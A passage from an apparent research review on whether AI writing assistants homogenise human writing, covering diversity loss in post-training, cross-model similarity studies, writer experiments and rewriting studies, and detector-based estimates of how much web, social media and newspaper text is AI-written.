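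Human ratings are only one part of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined the stages separately in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage. They asked each copy to answer every prompt 16 times and converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Similar texts should get similar lists, so they used the average distance between the embeddings as a measure of variety in meaning.

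The Think version of Olmo, which learns to reason before it answers, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. All of its examples came from two other AI models. The Instruct version, which learned from a broader set of sources, lost 38% in the same stage and another 23% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The two versions finished with 38% and 34% of the original variety. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards for good answers kept 93% on average.

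So Olmo lost much of its variety while it was learning to copy other models, before any training on ranked answers. The choice of training examples seems to matter as much as the training method. This also suggests one way different companies' assistants could grow alike, since a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's habits along with its knowledge.

Most of the lost variety was in content. In stories written from a prompt, the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the Think version, but a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. (The base model's wording may have been unusually repetitive because it ran at a lower randomness setting than its developers recommend.) A post-trained model may therefore tell much the same story in different sentences, which may still share a recognisable vocabulary and grammar.

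Some of the loss of variety is an improvement. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the reduction was among correct answers, and the rest came from the models making fewer mistakes. An AI judge chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues describe the result as better stories with formulaic variation, which is roughly what one would expect if many people repeatedly chose the better of two stories.

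The narrowing is easiest to see when no answer is better than another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked post-trained models to choose evenly among several options, over 94% of calls returned the same one. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that this problem worsens at every stage of post-training, even though the same models can correctly describe an even distribution.

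### One style or several

People use several AI assistants, and switching between them can make writing more varied only if the assistants differ from one another.

AI assistants plainly differ from one another in some respects. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five assistants and trained a classifier to identify which one had written each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced its accuracy, so much of the difference must lie in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the answers, which suggests that assistants also differ in what they include. The study tested assistants from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer test, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual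 Authors?* (2026), still found that reviews by six models fell into a separate cluster for each model.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of text and found the answers strikingly similar. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They compared answers by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, both described an iPhone case with the words "sleek, without compromising". Two models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because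 both belonged to the Qwen family.

In one well-known test, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence. Jiang and colleagues had reported, for scale, that answers to unrelated requests usually have a similarity score between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, because they share a subject and a format. So Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some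 real repetition remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

By this new baseline, an average similarity of 0.71 between two companies' models is about what two different ideas would score, and 0.82 is clearly higher. Some pairs of models may therefore give answers that have little in common beyond the request.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, and the rest used various other comparisons. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also favour that metaphor. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the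 submissions came from AI.

Sun and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. A classifier needs only a small, reliable difference. If one assistant uses a phrase 12 times per 1,000 words and another uses it 13 times, a classifier with enough text will tell them apart, even if every human community uses the phrase fewer than 10 times. Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so two answers about rivers score as similar even if one begins with "Certainly!" and the other with a heading. When Sun and colleagues compared answers on a standard measure of word overlap, those from different assistants scored 0.50 and those from the same assistant scored 0.66. The wording was less alike across assistants, but much of it was still shared.

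The expressions that AI models tend to use may also change across the whole industry at once. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) had three OpenAI models, one Anthropic model and one Korean model write 1,437 abstracts in Korean. Between them, the models reproduced most of the formal expressions that have recently become common in real Korean abstracts. The Korean model, released in late 2024, used the expressions that had peaked that year. This fits the idea that the expressions a model tends to use depend more on its generation than on the company that made it, though five models are a small sample.

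The five communities from earlier, which used a phrase 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 times per 1,000 words, can also illustrate what happens when users spread out over several assistants. Suppose that assistants again write half of the texts in each community, but that two assistants with rates of 10 and 14 replace the single one with a rate of 12. If every community uses both equally, the community averages are the same as with one assistant, and the variance between communities again falls from 8 to 2. The second assistant adds variety only within communities, where the variance rises from 11 to 13.

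The result is different if whole communities choose different assistants. When the three communities with the lowest rates use the assistant at 10 and the other two use the assistant at 14, the variance between communities is about 5.4. If they swap assistants, the variance falls to about 0.6, lower than with a single assistant. Competition between companies therefore preserves the differences between communities only if communities choose different assistants and their choices follow their existing differences.

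### Asking for a different style

Telling an assistant how to write works well for changing a single habit. Boggia asked Claude for texts in Italian, with a one-line instruction to avoid the "not X but Y" pattern. The pattern became 72% rarer in speeches, 70% rarer in argumentative essays and 48% rarer in promotional writing, where the change was not statistically significant. The two larger models stopped using it altogether. In speeches and essays, the instruction brought the overall rate down to roughly that of human writers.

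But removing a habit doesn't make writers more varied. If everyone adds the same line to their prompts, everyone's text loses the same rhetorical figure, and the communities in the earlier example remain just as similar, only with a new common rate. To restore variety, different people would have to ask for different things and get them.

Asking for an individual voice is less reliable. In the 2026 impersonation test, models tried to imitate particular reviewers, but each model's imitations still clustered together. Instructions about format don't remove the fingerprint either. When Sun and colleagues told four small models to keep answers under 100 words, their classifier still identified the right model 93% of the time. When they asked for plain text without lists or bold type, it was right 91.4% of the time. Asking a model to leave most of a text alone can also fail. In Abdulhai and colleagues'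 tests, even minimal edits increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

People who want more variety in general can reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on their 15 recent models, including one that asked for an unexpected comparison and one that told the model to avoid whatever most language models would say. The most effective rewording cast the model as a poet known for startling images, and it more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread out. Among answers that a model could sort by their main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The poet prompt seems to have made the wording more varied and the most common idea less dominant, without adding many new ideas.

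Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that post-trained models can describe a range of options better than they can choose from it. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with the probability of each. In tests on models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in one comparison, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. The researchers also asked people to rate how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

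| Text | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, asking for many answers, though it tested older models. Someone who asks for five versions of a post will usually publish only one. If users share the raters' preference for typical text, many will pick the most typical version, and some of the variety will be lost before anyone else sees it.

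Changing technical settings has done less to increase variety. A sampling method decides how a program picks each next word from the probabilities a model gives it. Jiang and colleagues tried one called min-p, which is supposed to increase variety, and 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7. They took this as a reason to change how companies train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity from it, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem on their own, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, which left variety as low as before. The results from rewording requests are better evidence, and they show that a fair amount of variety survives post-training and that users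 can get at it, though probably not all of it.

In Castro and colleagues' model, users with fairly ordinary tastes accept the default because correcting it takes effort. For *PersonaMail* (2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues watched eight people write delicate emails with existing tools and saw some of this effort. Some participants wrote long prompts explaining the whole relationship, and one described spending 20 minutes thinking before writing. Others typed a single word such as "polite" and then found that the draft didn't sound as they had meant. One participant always replaced the opening "I hope this message finds you well" and wished the software would remember.

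Yao and colleagues built a tool that asks about the situation and the writer's relationship with the recipient, lets people revise an email part by part, and saves their changes for next time. In a test with 16 people, participants rated its drafts 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for a standard assistant, and reusing saved preferences cut the time needed to set up a later email by 58.5%. These figures don't measure whether the participants' emails became less alike, which the theoretical case for personalisation depends on, and people could prefer the tool's drafts even if everyone received similar ones.

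## Controlled experiments with writers and with rewritten texts

Uniform model output doesn't automatically make people's writing uniform, because people edit, reject and add to what a model gives them. Comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't can mislead about the assistant's effect, because the two groups may already write differently. For example, if the forum members who use an assistant are mostly busy people who would have written short, conventional posts anyway, their posts would resemble one another more than other members' posts do, even if the assistant had changed nothing.

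Random assignment solves this problem, and so supports causal claims better than any other kind of evidence. If researchers assign the assistant by coin toss, the two groups of writers are otherwise the same on average. If the groups then differ in how similar their texts are, by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the assistant.

Similarity is a property of a group of texts, so most experiments compare a group in which everybody has the assistant with a group in which nobody does. These groups correspond to the rows for 100% and 0% adoption in the example of the five communities. Real platforms are closer to the mixtures in between, where overall variety could rise.

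### Essays and stories

Padmakumar and He (2023) ran one of the first experiments, reported in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 native English speakers with experience in writing or copy-editing to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on topics such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a participant wrote three essays in random order: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a related model also trained on human ratings. This produced 100 essays per condition, ten on each of ten topics.

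Pressing the tab key brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or reject. Writers asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted one about 70% of the time. The models wrote about a third of the characters, based on the software's record of every keystroke.

Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to its key points, then scored how much of the wording any two sets of key points shared in the same order. The average score was 0.1536 for essays written without a model, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. The increase of about 8% with InstructGPT was statistically significant, but the increase with GPT-3 could be due to chance. The share of five-word sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 0.9% without a model to 2.3% with InstructGPT.

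Writers used the two models about equally, so heavier reliance on InstructGPT can't explain its larger effect. The larger effect fits the evidence from model output that post-training narrows variety, and it shows that the narrowing persists even when people choose what to keep. The sentences that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so writers don't seem to have started imitating the model, at least in the 15 minutes that an essay took.

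The measured effect is modest partly because the models wrote only a third of each essay. If you compare a random passage from one essay with a random passage from another, a model will have written both only about one time in nine. Texts that people publish verbatim from an assistant could therefore be much more alike than these essays were.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested ideas instead of sentences. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and randomly gave them no AI help, the option of one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Each idea was three sentences long. Other participants rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative. Almost all of the improvement went to the least creative writers, as Doshi and Hauser explained in PsyPost's *New study on AI-assisted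 creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*. But the embeddings of the AI-assisted stories were also closer together. (Other researchers have since re-analysed the stories.)

These participants wrote their own stories from the ideas, so content can converge even when people don't paste in the assistant's sentences. The result resembles the game in Thejaswi and colleagues' model, where each writer gains from the assistant but the group loses variety. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, by Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also describes better individual work and less collective variety in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

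Everyone who asked for an idea, however, got one that the model had produced from a standard prompt, and nobody could discuss it with the model or ask for something stranger. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by having ten AI personas write 300 plots, which were diverse, and then giving people access to them. The paper concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everybody the same set-up, and that designers can avoid it. This is plausible, because if ten personas are spread evenly, two randomly chosen writers share one only about a tenth of the time. But somebody has to assign the personas. A person who opens an ordinary chatbot at home gets the same default as everybody else, and can't see that other people's stories are turning out much the same.

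### Two countries and one assistant

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 118 people from India and the United States to write about culturally specific subjects, with and without suggestions from a model. Their study came closer than either founding experiment to showing whether groups that start out different become more alike, which is the question for online communities. They illustrate homogenisation toward Western styles with a sentence about somebody's favourite celebrity that ends with Sylvester Stallone.

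The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and changed both what they said and how they said it. This is expected when one group's writing starts further from the assistant's usual output, as in the five-community example.

Americans also gained more efficiency from the suggestions than Indians did. For the Indian writers, the suggestions may have been useful enough to accept but often slightly wrong, as they are for the users whom the assistant serves worst in Castro and colleagues' model.

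The experiment gives stronger evidence that the suggestions changed people's writing than that culture explains why they affected Indian and American participants differently. Nationality can't be randomly assigned, and the two groups may also have differed in other ways, for example in education or in how much they had used such tools.

### How large the effect is on average

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies, using a method that accounts for several results coming from the same study. Each study had to compare people working with generative AI to people working without it, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). Most of the studies concerned text.

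*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same meta-analysis, reports an average effect of d = 0.334. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If similarity scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a random score from the AI group will be higher than a random score from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect is small, but it remained when the researchers varied their analysis, and they found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had produced it.

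The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in very open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A plausible explanation is that a narrow question has a few obviously good answers, and an assistant gives them to everyone.

De Rooij and Biskjaer suggest that a subtle effect becomes consequential when very many people use similar systems. In most of these experiments, however, everyone in the AI group already had access to the assistant. Wider adoption brings the public closer to that condition, but doesn't by itself make two texts more similar, on average, than they were in the AI group. Greater similarity would also require something else, such as heavier use than in the experiments, imitation by non-users, or retraining on text that has already converged.

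The meta-analysis defines homogenisation as a loss of diversity in meaning, so it is mainly evidence about content, and style does not necessarily become less diverse too. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, report three controlled experiments in which using AI made word choice more diverse and ideas less diverse. In human writing, varied words and varied ideas tend to go together, but in model writing this link was weaker or even reversed. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar split between words and ideas in the Olmo models' stories.

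Moon and colleagues also found that wording influenced raters. They judged the essays that people wrote after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, even when they considered many essays together and could have noticed the repeated ideas. If editors and forum members read the same way, they may not notice that content is converging, and so have little reason to resist it.

Texts with rich vocabularies can still sound alike if they share the same vocabulary. To find out whether an assistant makes style more uniform across writers, researchers have to compare how much the writers' texts vary in style before and after the assistant revises them.

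### Rewriting the same texts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) experimented on texts instead of participants in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, the final version of which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint site arXiv and 1,000 short stories from Reddit, all from before ChatGPT's release. They compared each rewrite with its original, so differences between authors can't explain the results.

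Each text got a score for the complexity of its writing, the average of five measures. Four concern vocabulary, such as the proportion of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence. The variance of these scores indicates how much the texts differ in complexity. It was 0.0090 for the original abstracts and 0.0091 for the original stories. After rewriting, it was:

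| Model and instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | 0.0071 | 0.0076 |
| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 0.0070 | 0.0063 |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| Llama 3, rephrase | 0.0064 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3, improve grammar | 0.0111 | 0.0069 |

The variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases. Ten of those falls were statistically significant, ranging from about 18% to 51%. In the remaining case, where Llama 3 improved the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose by 23%. Two tests of that rise gave different results. One gave a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the other clearly indicated an effect. Sourati and colleagues also tried ten other instructions, such as requests for more clarity or a smoother flow, and report that rewriting generally reduced variance.

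These figures give a rough first estimate of the conformity weight λ in Thejaswi and colleagues' model, which multiplies variance by (1 − λ)². The median change in the table, a fall of about 23%, corresponds to a λ of about 0.12, and the largest, for Llama 3 rephrasing stories, to about 0.3. Both are well below the 0.5 used in the worked examples. The conversion assumes that rewriting moves every text the same fraction of the way towards a single style, and it covers only complexity, not tone, layout or favourite phrases.

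Partial adoption is less likely to increase overall variety when people use an assistant to polish their drafts than when it writes whole texts in a style far from their own, as in the five-community example. Suppose Llama 3 rephrased half of the Reddit stories and left the others alone. The variance within the two halves would average 0.0068, compared with 0.0091 for the original stories. Any gap between the halves' average scores would add to the overall variance, but the total would exceed 0.0091 only if rephrasing had shifted the average score by about one standard deviation or more.

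The measure calls for caution because the proportion of different words usually falls as a text gets longer. A model that made long texts shorter and short texts longer could therefore reduce the variance without making the prose more uniform. Each figure in the table also comes from one model following one instruction, so a forum whose members asked for different kinds of help would keep more variety than any single figure suggests. In one of the paper's examples, about a captive tied to a chair, the narrator of the plain-language version could still turn from side to side, while the academic version reads "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

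Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserved meaning. The embeddings of the original and rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four of the researchers compared 20 pairs by hand and found almost no differences. But a sentence can lose a qualification or reverse a claim with little effect on its embedding, and Abdulhai and colleagues found changes of meaning in their own test.

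All three models are old, and newer ones may edit more lightly or more heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor test suggests that models still produce uniform output, but the models in that test were answering an open question, which is a different task from revising somebody's draft.

### After people stop using the assistant

If writers' texts stay more alike after they stop using an assistant, the assistant has changed their habits as well as their texts. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested whether this happens with 61 university students over a week. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first day, a randomly chosen half used it for the next five days, and everyone worked without it again on the seventh. They did one more task without help 30 days after the experiment.

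Each day the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object. They also proposed new features for a product, such as virtual reality glasses, but the follow-up included only the first task. The average similarity between students' lists, again the cosine similarity of embeddings, was:

| Day | Never used ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone alone) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
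| 2–6 (one group with ChatGPT) | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |
| 7 (everyone alone) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 (everyone alone) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Raters found the ChatGPT group's ideas more novel and more useful while the group had the assistant, but that advantage was gone on the seventh day. The similarity seemed to last longer. The gap in similarity was 0.06 at the follow-up, a little under half its average during the five days of use, and Liu and colleagues report it as highly significant.

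This is the most direct evidence of lasting convergence from these experiments, and it is weak. The gap was 0.03 on the seventh day and had doubled by the follow-up, but a habit picked up in five days should fade after people stop. The follow-up was a single question about uses for a sponge. The ChatGPT group's answers also covered more categories of use, 5.39 per person compared with 4.27, and longer lists have more chances to overlap. On a map of the answers' meanings, the ChatGPT group's answers were spread about as widely as the other group's on the seventh day, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.37.

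A group of 31 students yields 465 pairs of answers, and a statistical test that treats those pairs as independent will make the result look far more certain than a sample of 31 justifies.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence in the few studies that had looked for it, but Dolan notes that this conclusion is tentative because so little data supports it. Lists of uses for a sponge are also evidence about content rather than style. A student who kept coming up with uses for household objects like ChatGPT's might not have kept any of its punctuation or sentence structure.

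### From the experiment to the forum

Participants in these experiments usually respond to the same task, which makes their texts comparable but also gives the assistant nearly the same input every time. On a gardening forum, one member describes a leaking greenhouse and another a dying fig tree, so the assistant has different facts to work with. Since the meta-analysis found the most convergence in narrowly defined tasks, experiments on a shared question probably overstate how much content converges across a whole forum. They may be reasonably accurate for a thread in which many people answer the same question. Style depends less on the subject, so varied topics do less to prevent it from converging.

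Participants' motivation also matters, because those who want to finish quickly may accept the first suggestion, as *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out. The paper compares people working under different incentives because neither condition alone reproduces the real world. It uses a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and lets people converse with it freely. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words with or without the model. Raghavan's theory of competing producers also implies that incentives matter, so results from paid participants probably apply better to hotel reviews than to novels.

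The experiments may also understate convergence because they mostly study people who use AI to help them write, not to write for them. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most research leaves the person responsible for the text while the AI contributes suggestions or ideas, although people can now delegate much of the writing. A writer who asks for a finished post makes hardly any choices beyond those in the request, far fewer than one who accepts a few suggestions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues more generally that earlier studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and people, and so can't predict how diversity will change under other conditions.

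The experiments almost entirely leave out the community. Their participants are mostly strangers with no shared way of writing to lose, and nobody replies to them, votes on their posts or tells them they sound like a machine. Regular members of a forum learn its tone from such reactions. These reactions may drive AI prose out if members dislike it, or spread it faster than any experiment would suggest if members reward polish.

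Researchers could in principle test this by randomly assigning whole forums to two groups, then giving an assistant to every member in one group and to no one in the other. But so many people already use ChatGPT that it would be hard to keep the second group from using an assistant.

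## Estimates of how much public text is written with AI

An experiment can show how much an AI assistant changes the texts people write with it. The change in public writing also depends on how many published texts people write with these assistants. Researchers estimate this number with detectors, which are programs that predict whether AI wrote or edited a text.

### How detectors work, and how to correct for their mistakes

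Some detectors are models trained on many texts labelled as written by people or by AI, from which they learn differences in vocabulary and sentence structure. Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs, is one example. Others need no labelled examples and measure how predictable a text is, since AI prose tends to consist of words to which language models assign a high probability. Binoculars measures how improbable the text is according to one model, then divides this by how improbable a second model's predictions for the same passage are according to the first. The division keeps an unusual subject from making a text look human.

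Either kind of detector gives each text a score, and the researcher chooses the cut-off above which a text is flagged. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it does not flag. A higher cut-off flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts.

Because of both kinds of error, the share of flagged pages is not the share of AI pages. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 20% of pages. The flagged pages include 80% of the AI pages and 2% of the human ones, so:

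true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.78, or about 23%

Of 1,000 pages, about 231 would be written with AI. The detector would flag 185 of them, miss 46, and wrongly flag 15 of the 769 human pages. The resulting count of 200 is too low, but a raw count can also be too high. If the same detector flagged only 3% of pages, the true share would be 1.3%, and about two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

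The correction depends on accurate error rates, which vary a lot between kinds of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts in standard test sets. Among web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. The detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written test documents in English but only 36% of those in other languages.

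Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran the same model on 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, and 23.2% fell into its highest class, "AI-generated". But so did 6.6% of posts from 2012 to early 2022. Using the formula to correct for these false positives gives a true share of about 18% if the detector catches every AI post, and about 23% if it catches 80% of them. About half of the older posts fell into the two middle classes, between "human-written" and "AI-generated", so those classes are weak evidence that AI edited a particular post.

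### A corrected estimate for the web

Visokay and colleagues made this kind of correction in a study of 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. The snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026, and each page had to contain at least 500 characters of main text. A simple random sample would have included very few pages from the most important sites, so the researchers divided sites into six tiers by how central they are in the web's network of links and sampled from each tier.

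They ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page containing English. They used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 to measure false-alarm rates for different kinds of page, and labelled test sets to gauge how often the detectors catch AI text. They then jointly estimated the detectors' error rates and the share of AI pages using a Bayesian model, which starts with plausible ranges for unknown quantities and narrows them to fit the data. Finally, they weighted each kind of page by its share of the archive.

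In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% on English-only pages and 17% on pages with no English. On .com sites it was 29.5%, compared with about 6% on American government and university sites.

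The interval understates the uncertainty. A rise in flagged pages after 2022 could mean that there is more AI text or that the detectors are making more mistakes on human text, and the researchers have no labelled recent pages to tell which. They assumed that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Assuming no change raised the estimate to 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. When they let accuracy drift gradually in a small trial, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they could not tell from the data whether this version or the original was better.

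The second detector, Binoculars, also provides limited confirmation, since it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. Under the model, Binoculars misses most AI text on the web, so the estimate relies mainly on Open Pangram. The researchers checked Open Pangram against Pangram's more accurate commercial version on 20,100 pages from before 2022. Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of these pages and the commercial version flagged 2, with no overlap, which is good evidence that Open Pangram's early flags were false alarms. They did not run the commercial version on recent web pages, where it would have been most useful, because it was too expensive to use on the full sample. The large increase since 2022 is therefore much more certain than the exact figure of 24%.

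### What the distribution means for readers

The 24% figure counts every page equally, including pages that nobody visits. AI text was least common, at 11.6%, on the most central sites, a tier of about 900 that includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*. The share was 27.5% on the least central sites, which make up 90% of all sites. The two least central tiers, whose sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder, accounted for 79% of the overall increase since December 2021.

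Visokay and colleagues measured centrality with PageRank, which gives a site a high score if many other well-linked sites link to it. The score is also a rough measure of exposure, since it equals the share of time that somebody who clicked links at random would spend on the site. Over the whole period, the most central tier held about 4% of the pages but 30% of this exposure. Weighting the tiers by exposure instead of page numbers gives an AI share of roughly 16% to 21% in August 2026, somewhat lower than the share by page count. This estimate assumes only that the AI share rises from each tier to the next less central one, as the researchers found.

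People find articles through search engines, apps and social media feeds rather than at random, and Common Crawl can't reach much of what they read after logging in. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, cites the firm's separate research showing that AI-generated articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. Graphite suspects that these articles get less traffic than human-written ones, but did not measure it.

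The right weighting depends on the step of the argument. Exposure matters most for imitation, because people can imitate only what they read. Page counts are more relevant to the feedback loop, because developers train new models on text from Common Crawl, and an unread page can end up in the training data as easily as a popular one. Developers may filter out some of these pages, however. For differences between communities, a small hobby site matters even if few people visit it, because it may have had a distinctive style that could be lost.

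### New pages and all pages

Estimates can also differ because some cover only new pages and others cover everything still online. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of estimate for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They ran the detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third, which they describe as consistent with research on newly archived pages.

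Many pages in a snapshot of the web predate ChatGPT. If 35% of newer pages and no older pages were AI-written, an overall share of 10% would mean that about 29% of the snapshot was new. The real share of new pages could be quite different, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that a program can read. Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these pages are not a random subset of the web. The 35% figure therefore applies to dated pages, which probably include too many news articles and blog posts and too few shop or company pages.

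Graphite's estimate, which covers only new articles, is higher still. The firm ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 and averaged the results. The share that was primarily AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The detectors flagged fewer than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT, so false positives can't explain much of the increase. But the sample included only pages whose code labels them as articles. Because that label helps search engines, the sample may contain a lot of text that companies publish to attract search traffic.

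Graphite's plateau is consistent with the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found. If AI's share of new pages stays at half while new pages grow from 20% to 40% of the archive, AI's share of the whole archive rises from 10% to 20%. This may explain only part of the difference, because Graphite's sample is also narrower.

The gap between the Pew estimate and that of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Both used Open Pangram on pages from the same archive, a month apart, but Pew found AI text on 10% of English pages and Visokay and colleagues found it on 33%. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text. They calculate that the detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they had included everything, which is closer to Pew's figure but still higher.

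The Pew figure is also a raw count. Bestvater and colleagues' version of the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study, which suggests a stricter cut-off that would also miss more AI text. Even so, the detector would have to miss about 72% of AI pages for the true share to be 33%. Differences in the cut-off and in the pages counted could together explain the gap, but nobody has shown that they do.

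### Newspapers, official documents and social media

Detectors give more reliable results on edited news prose. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in summer 2025. It labelled 9.1% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. It wrongly flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles (0.1%) from before December 2022.

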